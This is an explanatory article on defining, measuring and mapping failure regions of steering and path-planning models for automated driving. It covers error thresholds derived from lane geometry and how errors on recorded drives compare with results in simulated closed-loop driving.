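# Finding and describing failure regions of regression models in automated driving

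## What is a driving regression model, and what is a failure region?

A driving regression model is a learned program that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into numbers on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle, a speed, or the points of a path for the car to follow. Regression means predicting quantities, whereas classification means picking a label from a list. A model that goes all the way from sensor data to a driving command or a planned path is called an end-to-end driving model. Engineers traditionally divided that work among separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their movement, and planning around them.

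Like any learned model, a driving regression model makes larger errors in some conditions than in others. A failure region is a set of conditions in which the errors are large enough, or harmful enough, to count as failures. A sharp bend under a low sun might be one. Test drives and simulations find individual failures, but developers repairing the model and authorities approving the car also need to know how far the failure region around each one extends and how often a car will encounter it on the road.

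### From steering angles to planned paths

The usual reference point for modern models is a network that NVIDIA later named PilotNet. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) fed it images from a single front camera and had it output 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. They used the inverse because r grows to infinity on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. Training adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to reduce the mean squared difference between its commands and the human driver's over about 72 hours of recorded driving. Recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of recovery from a bad position, so the group added images that mimic a car shifted or turned in its lane, each paired with a command that would bring it back within two seconds.

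The online school Udacity ran an open challenge on much the same task. Entrants had to predict the human driver's steering angle from an image with the lowest root mean square error (*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, 2019). Several entries became standard test subjects for later research. *DeepTest* (2017), for example, used Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. The data set scales steering angles to between -1 and 1, where 1 is 25 degrees. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues reran three entries on the 5,614 test images and found average errors of 0.034, 0.055 and 0.039, or roughly 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees (*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, 2021).

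Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that PilotNet switched from predicting a steering angle to predicting a path of 100 three-dimensional points, one metre apart, which a separate controller steers along. One reason was that the same steering angle takes different cars along different paths, depending on their geometry and dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope. Another was that a steering angle doesn't show where the car will go after the next instant. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call paths the dominant output in current research.

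NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) shows how much more complex the models that produce that output have become. The model takes images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes out a short chain of reasoning in words, and produces 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, coded as an acceleration and a curvature for each step. It generates them by flow matching, which turns random noise into a path, so one scene can yield more than one path. By default it produces one path per scene, though a setting raises the number, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). Other planners generate a batch of candidates and then select one, an approach that *MeanFuser* (2026) describes as common. The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 candidates, each with eight positions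 half a second apart, and picks the one with the highest predicted score.

For testing purposes, a model that chooses among candidate paths is still a regression model, because it sends the controller a sequence of real numbers that can be slightly or far off a safe path. It can fail because none of the candidates is good or because the scoring ranks a good one too low. If the model samples at random, the same scene can produce a failure on one run and none on the next.

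### Errors without a wrong class

An image classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit has clearly made a mistake. A steering model almost never matches the human driver's angle exactly, so if any mismatch counted as a failure, it would fail on practically every frame. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy et al., 2024), a study of failure detection in regression models generally, calls the notion of failure highly subjective because the tolerable error differs from one use to another.

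An average error does not show where a model fails. Suppose one model is off by 1 degree on every frame, and another is exact on 19 frames in 20 and off by 20 degrees on the other. Both have a mean absolute error of 1 degree. Their root mean square errors differ (1 degree against about 4.5), but that measure does not show whether the 20-degree errors occurred in an empty car park or on a bridge.

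Distance from the recorded path is also an unreliable measure of harm, because the recorded path is only one of many acceptable ones. Guan and colleagues point out that a driver turning across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or go. The recording shows only what one driver did that day. Rao and colleagues bent and stretched recorded paths, simulated each variant against the recorded traffic, and kept up to 32 per scene that passed their safety and comfort checks and differed from one another by at least 0.25 metres on average. This gave 2.61 million acceptable paths across 95,998 scenes, or about 27 per scene.

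Failures also differ in severity, which a count of failures doesn't show. *When and How Severely* (2026) took 4,156 pairs of outputs in which a driving model's written reasoning had changed, and sorted them into bands by severity. The two worst bands contained 2.9% of the pairs for lane keeping and 11.8% of the pairs for stop signals.

### Open loop, closed loop, and the conditions of use

Testers run these models in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they play recorded images to the model and compare its outputs with those in the recording. The model's outputs don't move the car, so an error on one frame doesn't affect the next image. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, so each output moves the car slightly and changes the camera's view, and small errors can add up or cancel.

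Closed-loop tests on public roads are slow and risky, so most closed-loop testing takes place in a simulator, a program that computes the motion of the vehicle and the images its cameras would capture. Some simulators, such as the open-source CARLA or the commercial PreScan, render an artificial world. NVIDIA's first simulator used recorded video and shifted each image to approximate the view from wherever the network had steered the virtual car. When the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put the car back. By 2020, the PilotNet group reported an average of about 500 km of highway driving before a human had to take over. To repair the network, a developer needs to know where failures occur, but this average only measures how often they occur.

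Describing where a model fails requires a list of the possible conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the makers designed the system for, such as divided highways in daylight without snow. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) turns an ODD into a mathematical space by giving each continuous parameter a lower and an upper bound and each discrete parameter a list of permitted values. A concrete scenario, in which every parameter has a fixed value, is a single point in that space.

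### The failure region defined

Let X be the set of possible inputs or test situations and x one of them. A severity function g gives each x a number that rises as the outcome gets worse. In open loop, g could be the absolute steering error on an image. In closed loop, it could be the largest cross-track error of a drive, that is, the greatest sideways distance between the centre of the vehicle and the centre of its lane. With a threshold t, the failure region is

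$$F=\{x\in X : g(x)>t\}.$$

The failure criterion consists of g and t. A defensible t depends on factors such as lane width, speed and how long the error lasts. Raising t can shrink F but never enlarge it, so the size of a region means little unless t is also given. For example, NVIDIA's simulator used a limit of 1 metre in 2016, while Ul Haq and colleagues counted a lane departure at 1.5 metres. On the same drives, NVIDIA's criterion would give a region at least as large as theirs.

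The idea of a failure region comes from software testing. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier studies in which the inputs that made a program fail formed blocks or strips more often than scattered points. If this pattern holds, inputs close to a known failure are likely to fail too. However, the studies concerned faulty conventional programs, and neural networks may not follow the same pattern.

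The boundary of F consists of the points that have both passes and failures arbitrarily close by. At boundary points where g is continuous, g(x) = t. Distinct values of a discrete parameter can't be arbitrarily close, so F has a separate slice for each value, such as rain, snow or sunshine. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) measures a boundary in the behaviour of driving agents as a single parameter changes, the width of a gap ahead of the car. The study narrowed the gap step by step, repeated the run at each width, and found a clear point at which one agent stopped trying to pass through. CARLA's composite driving score was less informative, because an agent can raise it by committing infractions to make more progress. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) notes that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially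 with the number of parameters.

To get from a region to a risk takes one more ingredient, a distribution p that describes how often each x occurs in the intended use. The failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int_F p(x)\,dx .$$

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines the failure probability as the probability of failure for a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution over the ODD. When scenarios rarely fall in the failure region F, estimating this probability takes special sampling methods. If the same x sometimes passes and sometimes fails, because the traffic varies or the model samples its path, let q(x) be the probability of failure at x. The failure region is then the set where q(x) exceeds a stated level, and the failure probability is the integral of q(x)p(x) over all of X, including places outside the region where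 failures are possible but uncommon.

The distribution p is easy to neglect. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that some studies derive p from databases of real driving, while others assume that every parameter value is equally likely. Under the second assumption, the failure probability equals the share of the parameter space that F fills. Huang and colleagues define "failure rate" as this share, which is a reasonable measure of a program's faults but can be badly misleading for a car.

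### Three spaces to draw it in

X can be a set of images. PilotNet's input in 2020 was 209 by 113 pixels in three colour channels, so each image is a point with 70,851 coordinates. Pixel space suits questions about variations of a single image, such as how far its brightness can change before the steering error exceeds t. It is nearly useless for describing a region, because nobody can interpret a shape in 70,851 dimensions, almost every point is visual noise that no camera will ever record, and p is unknown.

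Scenario parameters are far fewer. Ul Haq and colleagues described a test drive by 32 attributes of the road, the vehicle, the weather and the surroundings, with rules to exclude impossible or illegal combinations. A region described by such parameters can go into a report or be compared with an ODD, and a simulator can reproduce any point in it. For many parameters, there are also records of how often each value occurs. However, the space contains only what somebody thought to list. It is also still large, since ten values for each of 32 parameters would give 10^32 combinations. Recorded data may cover very little of it. For example, the Udacity test drive contains only sunny weather.

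Learned features are the numbers that the network computes between the input pixels and the steering output. The image layers of the 2020 PilotNet produce 10,240 features, which the next layer reduces to 256. Images that the network processes in similar ways tend to be close together in feature space, so this space is good for grouping failures in recorded drives whose parameters nobody wrote down. But its axes have no names, so a person still has to look at the grouped images and work out what they share. Retraining the network also changes the features.

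A simulator turns parameters into pixels and the network turns pixels into features, so it is easy to get the pixels and features for any parameter setting. It is much harder to work back from a cluster of features to a description of the parameters, such as "low sun, tight bend".

### An invented example: low sun on a bend

All the numbers that follow are invented, but trouble with the sun has a real precedent. Bojarski and colleagues (2020) recall that DAVE, the small robot car whose design PilotNet drew on, tended to steer towards the sun whenever it was low on the horizon.

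Suppose a team tests a lane-keeping model in a simulator, always driving towards the sun, with two parameters: sun height h from 1 to 45 degrees in steps of 1 degree, and curve radius r from 25 to 1,000 metres in steps of 25. That makes 45 × 40 = 1,800 tests. Severity is the largest cross-track error of the drive, and the threshold is 1 metre. Let the simulated drives happen to follow the rule

$$g(h,r)=1.95-0.1\left(h+\frac{r}{25}\right)\ \text{metres},$$

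with a floor of 0.2 metres, since no drive is perfect. Part of the grid then looks like this, with failures in bold:

| Sun height | r = 50 m | r = 100 m | r = 150 m | r = 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | **1.55 m** | **1.35 m** | **1.15 m** | 0.95 m |
| 4° | **1.35 m** | **1.15 m** | 0.95 m | 0.75 m |
| 6° | **1.15 m** | 0.95 m | 0.75 m | 0.55 m |
| 8° | 0.95 m | 0.75 m | 0.55 m | 0.35 m |

A single failure is one bold cell in the grid, such as the one at 4 degrees and 100 metres, where the car strays by 1.15 metres. One cell isn't enough to tell whether the sun, the bend or both caused the failure. The failure region is the whole triangle of 36 failing cells in the corner of the grid. Its boundary is the line h + r/25 = 9.5, so with the sun at 4 degrees, the model passes on curves with a radius above 137.5 metres and fails on tighter ones.

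Those 36 cells are 2% of the 1,800 tests. Suppose that 4% of the car's intended use is driving towards a sun at 8 degrees or lower, that 4.5% is on bends of 200 metres or tighter, and that the two are independent. Both conditions then occur together in 0.18% of driving. The grid has 64 cells that meet both conditions, and if driving spreads evenly over them, the 36 failing cells account for about 0.1% of driving.

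The 2% depends on how the team drew its grid, and would have dropped to 1% with no change to the model if the grid had continued up to a sun height of 90 degrees. The 0.1% depends on where the car drives. On a mountain shuttle route with low sun ahead for 20% of the driving and tight bends for 40%, still independent and evenly spread, the same 36 cells would make up 4.5% of the driving.

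## How large must a steering error be to count as a failure?

A limit on steering error is harder to justify than a limit on how far a car may stray from the middle of its lane, which can be based on the known widths of lanes and cars. Some researchers compare the steering output with a human driver's angle, with the same model's output on an altered image, or with the outputs of other models. Others ignore the angle and look at what the car does. What the car does is the best guide, and simple geometry converts a limit on its position into a steering tolerance in degrees. For a car in a 3.5-metre lane, the tolerance at the front wheels is a little under 1 degree at 20 mph and about a ninth of that at 60 mph.

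### Comparison with the human driver

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a model on recordings from Swiss roads to predict the driver's steering-wheel angle and speed. They counted a failure whenever either prediction differed from the human's value by more than a set limit, and tried three pairs of limits: 5 degrees and 2 km/h, 7 degrees and 3 km/h, and 10 degrees and 5 km/h. For their warning system, they classed a two-second stretch of road as hazardous if any sample in it exceeded either limit.

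Those are degrees at the steering wheel, which in their data turns up to 720 degrees each way. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, a typical value for a passenger car, turning the steering wheel 10 degrees turns the front wheels about two thirds of a degree. A threshold in degrees is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which angle it refers to.

The unit of the steering values in the Udacity recordings is uncertain. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built *DeepTest*, took the values to be front-wheel angles, with 1 standing for 25 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues adopted this reading but noted in a footnote that they found no explicit information about the unit anywhere else. If the 25 degrees refer to the steering wheel instead, the errors at the front wheels are about fifteen times smaller than both groups assumed.

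The human driver's steering angle is a convenient reference because every recorded frame comes with one, but it is not very reliable. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, only angles above about 3 degrees in the Udacity test drive belong to real curves, and smaller ones are the driver's natural fluctuations, which occur even on a straight road. With a limit of 1 degree, many of the errors counted as failures would come from these fluctuations. Hecker and colleagues found that their failure predictor did much better with loose limits than with strict ones, and they suggested that noise in their recordings had too much influence under strict limits.

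### Several correct answers

Many of the failures that Hecker and colleagues mapped were at intersections, partly because their model had no route and so couldn't predict which way the driver would turn. If it predicted a left turn and the driver turned right, this counted as a failure, even though turning left may have been safe. Loosening the limit doesn't solve this, since a left turn and a right turn differ by far more than 10 degrees. The model also failed at sharp corners, in congested traffic and among pedestrians, where differing from the driver isn't necessarily bad either.

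Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that failures are inherently hard to define for regression because a single steering output has no expected value. The best angle in a new situation is generally unknown, and even if it were known, someone would have to decide how large a deviation to allow. They think it more realistic to ask whether a series of inaccurate outputs leads to a failure of the whole system. They define a network as misbehaving if its outputs cause the system containing it to violate its requirements.

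Their example is a 90-degree bend where a model might choose one steering angle at 60 mph and half that angle at 30 mph. This isn't ideal, because in the simplest geometry a given curve needs the same angle at any speed, so the difference would have to come from tyre slip or from the car taking another line through the bend. The conclusion doesn't depend on this example, since two drivers can take the same bend on different lines, with different angles at every moment, and both stay in lane.

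The largest acceptable steering error can be calculated in advance for a given speed, room in the lane and duration of the error, but no single limit in degrees holds for all combinations of the three.

### Consistency and disagreement

Tian and colleagues tried to get around the missing correct answer by testing for consistency. Rain, fog, blur or a slightly darker picture shouldn't change where a car steers, so they altered recorded images in these ways and looked for outputs that moved too much. Software testers call such an expected relationship between two runs a metamorphic relation. Demanding identical angles would have produced a flood of false alarms, so the group settled on a looser rule:

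$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{t,i})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human's angle for image i, $\theta_{t,i}$ is the model's angle for the altered image, and MSE_orig is the model's mean squared error on the unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. An output that breaks the inequality counts as a failure.

So the rule compares the model's output with the human driver's steering, not with the model's output on the original image. Each model gets a fixed error limit, which is wider for models with larger errors on ordinary images. The number of failures also depends heavily on λ. In artificial rain, the three models together had 6,133 failures with λ = 1, 741 with λ = 5, and 63 with λ = 10.

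It is surprisingly hard to say how many degrees λ = 5 allows. Tian and colleagues list a mean squared error of 0.06 for the model Chauffeur. Taken at face value, this gives a limit of √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55 on the scaled angle, or about 14 degrees. But Ul Haq and colleagues list 0.058 as Chauffeur's reported *root* mean square error in the Udacity challenge. If the 0.06 is really the root, the limit is √5 × 0.06 = 0.13, or about 3.4 degrees. (Neither paper makes this calculation.)

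*DeepTest* checked the 6,339 failures from its main setting by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, though it acknowledges that such a check is subjective. Some alterations change the correct steering angle. After a 30-degree rotation, for example, nobody can tell where the car should steer without looking at the altered image. For simple alterations such as blur, shifts and brightness, *DeepTest* therefore kept only the settings at which the model's overall error stayed close to its error on the original images. This reduces false alarms, but it also discards any setting that raised the model's error on most images, which is what someone mapping a failure region would want to find.

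*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) extends consistency to entire simulated drives. It treats two test cases as logically equivalent if they allow exactly the same safe ways of driving. For example, putting another vehicle behind one that is already approaching should make no difference to the car under test. Such a test needs no human reference, but it can't catch a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that drifts into the next lane both with and without the extra vehicle.

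Comparing the outputs of several models is another substitute for a reference. Tian and colleagues describe DeepXplore, an earlier method by Pei and colleagues that searches for inputs on which several networks give inconsistent outputs. No one has to label the inputs. However, models trained on the same recordings may share a weakness and give the same wrong angle. Their outputs can also differ without any model failing when several angles are acceptable.

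Disagreement between models also doesn't show which one is wrong. On several simulated drives, Ul Haq and colleagues found average errors above 5 degrees for Chauffeur and below 2.5 degrees for the other two models. Comparing the three would have flagged those drives, but the researchers needed reference angles, which the simulator computed from the shape of the road, to tell that Chauffeur was at fault. Disagreement is more useful for choosing which drives to inspect than for deciding whether a model has failed.

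### Limits on what the car does

Stocco and Calzana concentrated on two of the ways a car could violate its requirements, collisions and drives that went out of bounds. They also mention discomfort, such as when the steering angle changes too fast, the car weaves around the centreline, or it brakes excessively. Each of these needs its own limit, and a car can be uncomfortable without coming near the edge of its lane.

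For lane keeping, the limit follows from the requirement that no part of the car leaves the lane. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, simulated a car 2.164 metres wide, mirrors included, in a lane of 3.5 metres. A centred car then has this much room on each side:

$$\frac{3.500-2.164}{2}=0.668\ \text{metres}.$$

On the advice of domain experts, Ul Haq and colleagues used a looser limit, judging a drive unacceptable from about 1 metre off the lane centre. They counted a lane departure only at 1.5 metres. In Ghalan and colleagues' lane, a car of that width would be a third of a metre over the line at 1 metre off centre. In a lane of 3.75 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide would be over by only 2.5 centimetres. Whether 1 metre is a reasonable limit or too generous therefore depends on the road.

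### From lane width to degrees

Ghalan and colleagues convert the 0.668 metres into a steering angle using the kinematic bicycle model. This model replaces the car's four wheels with a steered front wheel and a fixed rear wheel, and assumes that neither slips sideways. Let v be the speed, L the wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles), and d a constant steering error in radians, added to the angle the road requires.

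1. With a steering angle δ, the car's heading changes at the rate (v/L) tan δ, which for small angles is close to vδ/L. An error d therefore produces a heading error that grows steadily, reaching vdt/L after t seconds.
2. A car pointing slightly away from the lane direction moves sideways at its speed times the sine of the heading error. For small angles, this is about v²dt/L.
3. Adding up that sideways movement from 0 to T seconds gives the offset

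$$y=\frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,d .$$

Setting y equal to the available room and solving for d gives the steering tolerance:

$$d_{\text{tol}}=\frac{2Ly}{v^2T^2}.$$

Ghalan and colleagues' car had a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and drove at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph), and they set T to 1.85 seconds. The tolerance is then

$$d_{\text{tol}}=\frac{2\times3.005\times0.668}{8.94^2\times1.85^2}\approx0.0147\ \text{radians}\approx0.84^\circ .$$

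By the end of the 1.85 seconds, the car has travelled about 16.5 metres and points about 4.6 degrees away from the lane direction.

T is how long a systematic error lasts before the model's own driving corrects it or the car leaves the lane. The lane, the car and the speed can all be measured, but the group fitted T on a single simulated highway, from the steering bias at which laps began to go wrong. They then reused it unchanged on a second simulated road. They report that every highway verdict stays the same over a range of T values spanning a factor of 1.7. That range includes the roughly 1.5 seconds that human drivers need to react to a surprise.

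That shows the models tested on the highway were mostly well inside or well outside the limit, but it doesn't establish the limit itself. The tolerance depends on the square of T, so changing T by a factor of 1.7 changes the tolerance by a factor of 2.9. With T at 1.5 seconds, the tolerance would be 1.3 degrees instead of 0.84. A model that takes more or less time to correct itself would need a different T.

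The formula also assumes that the car starts in the middle of the lane and points straight along it. If the car is already 0.3 metres off centre in the direction the error pushes it, only 0.368 metres remain and the tolerance falls to 0.46 degrees.

### The 2.5-degree threshold

Ul Haq and colleagues derived a steering error limit of about 2.5 degrees from their 1-metre limit on how far the car may stray. They assumed that the car travels at 30 km/h and takes 2.7 seconds to stray that far, using a conservative reaction time for braking. Their steering limit is three times Ghalan and colleagues' tolerance, although the speeds are similar and the error lasts longer, which should make the limit smaller.

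The paper gives no formula, and the reconstruction that follows is not in it. At 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds. If it travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees away from the lane direction, it moves sideways by

$$22.5\times\sin 2.5^\circ\approx0.98\ \text{metres}.$$

This matches their figure almost exactly. But it treats the 2.5 degrees as a constant heading error, as though the car had pointed slightly the wrong way from the start and then driven straight on. A constant steering error keeps turning the car, so the heading error grows. With an assumed wheelbase of 2.7 metres, the bicycle model gives

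$$d_{\text{tol}}=\frac{2\times2.7\times1}{22.5^2}\approx0.0107\ \text{radians}\approx0.6^\circ .$$

In the same model, a steering error of 2.5 degrees held for 2.7 seconds would move the car about 4 metres sideways, more than the width of a lane.

On this reading, Ul Haq and colleagues' threshold was about four times too lenient. One of their own drives fits the smaller figure, since the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre even though the steering error never reached 1 degree on any image. In the bicycle model, a 1-degree error held for 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h gives an offset of 1.6 metres. They note that halving their threshold to 1.25 degrees would change the counts but not their conclusion that tests on recorded images are too optimistic.

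Replacing the 2.5-degree threshold with 0.6 degrees wouldn't solve the problem either. On their scale, 0.6 degrees is 0.024, and all three models had a larger average error than that on the real Udacity images, so all three would fail. That may be unfair, because the average counts errors to the left and to the right alike, even where they cancel. If the data's unit is not what everyone has assumed, both thresholds are also in the wrong units.

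### One threshold, many speeds

The tolerance is proportional to 1/v², so doubling the speed divides it by four. The table below uses the same lane, car and T as Ghalan and colleagues and changes only the speed. The third column converts the tolerance to a steering-wheel angle, using a steering ratio of 15 to 1. The last column is for an invented model whose sustained steering error, at every speed, is 1.2 degrees with the sun on the horizon and falls by 0.1 degrees for each degree the sun rises.

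| Speed | Tolerance at the front wheels | Tolerance at the steering wheel | Sun heights at which the invented model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.97° | 14.5° | below 2.3° |
| 50 km/h | 0.35° | 5.2° | below 8.5° |
| 80 km/h | 0.14° | 2.0° | below 10.6° |
| 100 km/h | 0.09° | 1.3° | below 11.1° |

With a fixed threshold of 0.84 degrees, the invented model would fail below a sun height of 3.6 degrees at every speed. This failure region would be too large at 30 km/h and much too small at 100 km/h, where the model actually fails with the sun up to three times as high. A reader would wrongly conclude that speed does not affect when the model fails.

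Hecker and colleagues' limits have the same problem. Under these assumptions, their strictest limit, 5 degrees at the steering wheel, is about right at 51 km/h, and their loosest, 10 degrees, is about right at 36 km/h. Both are too strict in slower traffic and too lenient on a motorway.

The figures for high speeds are rough. Tyres slip sideways, and at motorway speeds most cars turn less for a given steering angle than the bicycle model predicts, so the true tolerance is probably larger. Fast roads also tend to have wider lanes, and T may change with speed. These effects make the tolerance fall less steeply with speed, but they don't justify using the same threshold in degrees at all speeds.

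### Planned paths

A model that outputs a path gives positions in metres, so no conversion from degrees is needed. The obvious criterion for failure is the distance between the planned path and the recorded one. However, more than one path may be correct, so a large distance does not always mean the plan was wrong. The criterion can also reward the wrong behaviour. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, distance errors favour models that simply extend the car's current motion.

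Other criteria check whether the car's outline would leave the drivable area or hit something along the path. In closed loop, testers apply the same checks to the path the car actually takes. Gao and colleagues applied them to 269 turns at junctions in three simulators built from real recordings. They counted five kinds of failure: an at-fault collision, leaving the drivable area, not taking the turn, stalling, and never reaching the junction. They did not count crossing a lane marking or running a red light, because they were testing only whether the models could turn. If another vehicle caused a collision, they disregarded the contact or left the turn out of the statistics.

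A car that misses a turn on its route may still have driven safely. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports failures of this kind too. One system left its specified route at intersections with traffic lights from all four starting states in the test. No limit on lane position or distance to other vehicles would have detected this.

The failure rate can change considerably depending on which events count as failures. *TrajWAM* (2026) describes a driving model that reached its destination on 190 of 220 simulated routes. On 24 of those 190, it committed an infraction, such as a route deviation, a collision or leaving its lane (driving too slowly is not counted here). Its failure rate is 14% if it only has to arrive and 25% if it also has to avoid these infractions.

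Map errors can also make acceptable steering look like a failure. When Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives in one of their simulators, 12 of 113 turns left the mapped drivable area, all by less than 0.8 metres. Either those drivers cut corners or the mapped area was too narrow. Anyone who counts leaving the drivable area as a failure should test the human drives first, since the criterion may fail a model for doing what the human did.

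Distance alone is also not enough to judge a steering error, because a planned path can begin within centimetres of a good one and still point the car out of its lane. Gao and colleagues tested three models, each on turns it normally passed, but shifted or rotated the car slightly at the entry to the junction. Shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres caused a failure in 1 of 176 runs. Rotating it by 4 degrees towards one side made the models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. The harmful side depended on the model, and rotating the car the other way caused no failures. A car that keeps going 4 degrees off course is 0.7 metres out of place after 10 metres, which is more than the total spare room in the lane that Ghalan and colleagues used.

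Whether a path fails also depends on the controller that follows it. When Gao and colleagues swapped the controller in one simulator, their own model passed half as many turns.

### Errors that persist and errors that cancel

The steering tolerance applies to an error that lasts for T seconds. If the error d(t) changes over that time, the same bicycle model gives an offset of

$$y(T)=\frac{v^2}{L}\int_0^T (T-t)\,d(t)\,\mathrm{d}t .$$

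Steering errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and an early error moves the car further off course than a late one because the car has longer to drift. Suppose Ghalan and colleagues' car steers 2 degrees too far left for 0.2 seconds and then 2 degrees too far right for 0.2 seconds. It ends up about 4 centimetres to the left, pointing straight ahead again. If it instead steers 2 degrees too far left for the full 1.85 seconds, the average absolute error is still 2 degrees, but the car ends up 1.6 metres to the left.

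Ghalan and colleagues first compared the deviation in the worst frame of a lap with the tolerance. This rejected models that drove cleanly and put two test cases in the wrong order. They write that no other threshold would have fixed this. They switched to the average of the signed deviations along the lap, in which a spike that soon reverses has little effect.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues supports the idea that the direction of a steering error matters more than its size. They reran turns that models had failed, rotating each planned path by the car's current heading error to point it back towards the human's path. The median correction was only 0.7 degrees in one simulator and 1.8 in another. These corrections rescued 7 of 10, 9 of 19 and 20 of 42 failed turns in three sets of tests. Rotations of the same size, but left or right at random, rescued only 0, 2 and 1.

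However, averaging the steering error over a whole lap can hide failures, because errors to the left and right cancel out. Ghalan and colleagues derived their tolerance for an error lasting 1.85 seconds, but a lap takes several minutes. If a model steers 1.5 degrees too far left for three seconds in one bend and 1.5 degrees too far right for three seconds in another, its average error is zero, but the car leaves its lane in both bends.

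Something like this may have happened on their second road. In fog, one model's average bias was only 0.69 of the tolerance, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The group explains this by pointing to intermediate fog, where the bias was just over the tolerance, but the car had driven only in full-strength fog, so this doesn't explain why it left the lane. Errors in different places may have cancelled in the average, or the model may have steered worse once the car was off-centre, where the images differ from those used in the calculation. Averaging over a moving window of about T seconds would follow the derivation more closely and would detect the two bad bends, though not errors that appear only when the car is already out of position.

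## Do errors on recorded drives reveal what happens when the model drives?

Errors on recorded drives only partly reveal what happens when the model drives. If a steering model makes large errors on images taken from a well-driven car (open loop), it will usually leave its lane when it drives through the same scenario (closed loop). Small errors are much weaker evidence that it will stay in its lane. When Ul Haq and colleagues ran both tests on the same scenarios, about three quarters of those that their models passed in open loop ended in failure in closed loop. Some newer open-loop scores better predict which of several models drives best, but they don't show where any one model fails.

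### How small errors accumulate

When a model drives the car (closed loop), steering slightly too far left means its next image comes from slightly further left. The error fades if the model then steers back. Researchers call it compounding error when the model instead steers left again and the car drifts to positions that are rare in the training recordings, where the model's errors tend to be larger.

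A simple calculation shows why open-loop errors can mislead. Suppose that on a straight road, a model has a constant steering error of b degrees when the car is centred, and steers back by k degrees for every metre the car is off-centre. The car drifts until the two cancel, which happens at an offset of

$$y=\frac{b}{k}\ \text{metres},$$

provided the model also corrects its heading well enough not to weave. Take two invented models in the lane from the previous section, which leaves the car 0.668 metres of room on each side. One has an error of 0.2 degrees but corrects by only 0.1 degrees per metre, so its drift would end 2 metres from the centre, far outside the lane. The other has an error of 0.6 degrees but corrects by 2 degrees per metre, so it settles 0.3 metres from the centre. The model with three times the error is the one that stays in its lane. Images taken from the lane centre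 reveal b, but they contain almost no information about k.

Gao and colleagues, who built the LaWanle benchmark of turns at junctions, measured how a model's plans get worse once it leaves the human's positions. When a model called garage planned from positions on the recorded human drive, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a 1-metre corridor around the human's path on 2–3% of frames inside junctions. When garage planned from positions it had reached itself, this happened on 12% of frames.

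Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in an early study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained a varied set of steering models in the CARLA simulator and compared their errors on recorded images with how well they drove. The correlation was weak, and two models with the same error could differ dramatically in driving quality. Errors on images from side cameras, which faced 30 degrees left and right, predicted driving quality better than errors from the front camera alone. This is probably because a side camera's view resembles what the model would see after turning away from the road, so it tests whether the model steers back.

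### The same scenarios in open and closed loop

Codevilla and colleagues compared whole models, but Ul Haq and colleagues compared individual scenarios, which is more useful for finding a failure region. They tested three models from the Udacity challenge (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) in 90 scenarios, enough to cover the pairwise combinations of values for the scenarios' 32 attributes.

For the open-loop test, the simulator produced images along the road, each with its correct steering angle, and a model passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, the model steered the simulated car through the same scenario and passed if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the lane centre. Both tests used simulated images, so a difference between real and simulated images can't explain why the results differed.

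| Model | Passed both | Passed open loop only | Passed closed loop only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

The two tests disagreed in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In all but two of these cases, the model passed the open-loop test but strayed too far when it drove the car. The two exceptions were borderline in both tests, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car passed the driving test only because the road was too short for it to drift further.

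They conclude that large open-loop errors always led to severe safety violations, though the table's totals show this in 74 of 76 cases, or 97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting failure every time would have been right for 224 of all 270 closed-loop drives, or 83%. An open-loop pass was even less informative. Of the 194 scenarios that the models passed in open loop, 150 ended in closed-loop failure. That is 77%, only slightly below the overall rate. The open-loop test caught only a third of the closed-loop failures.

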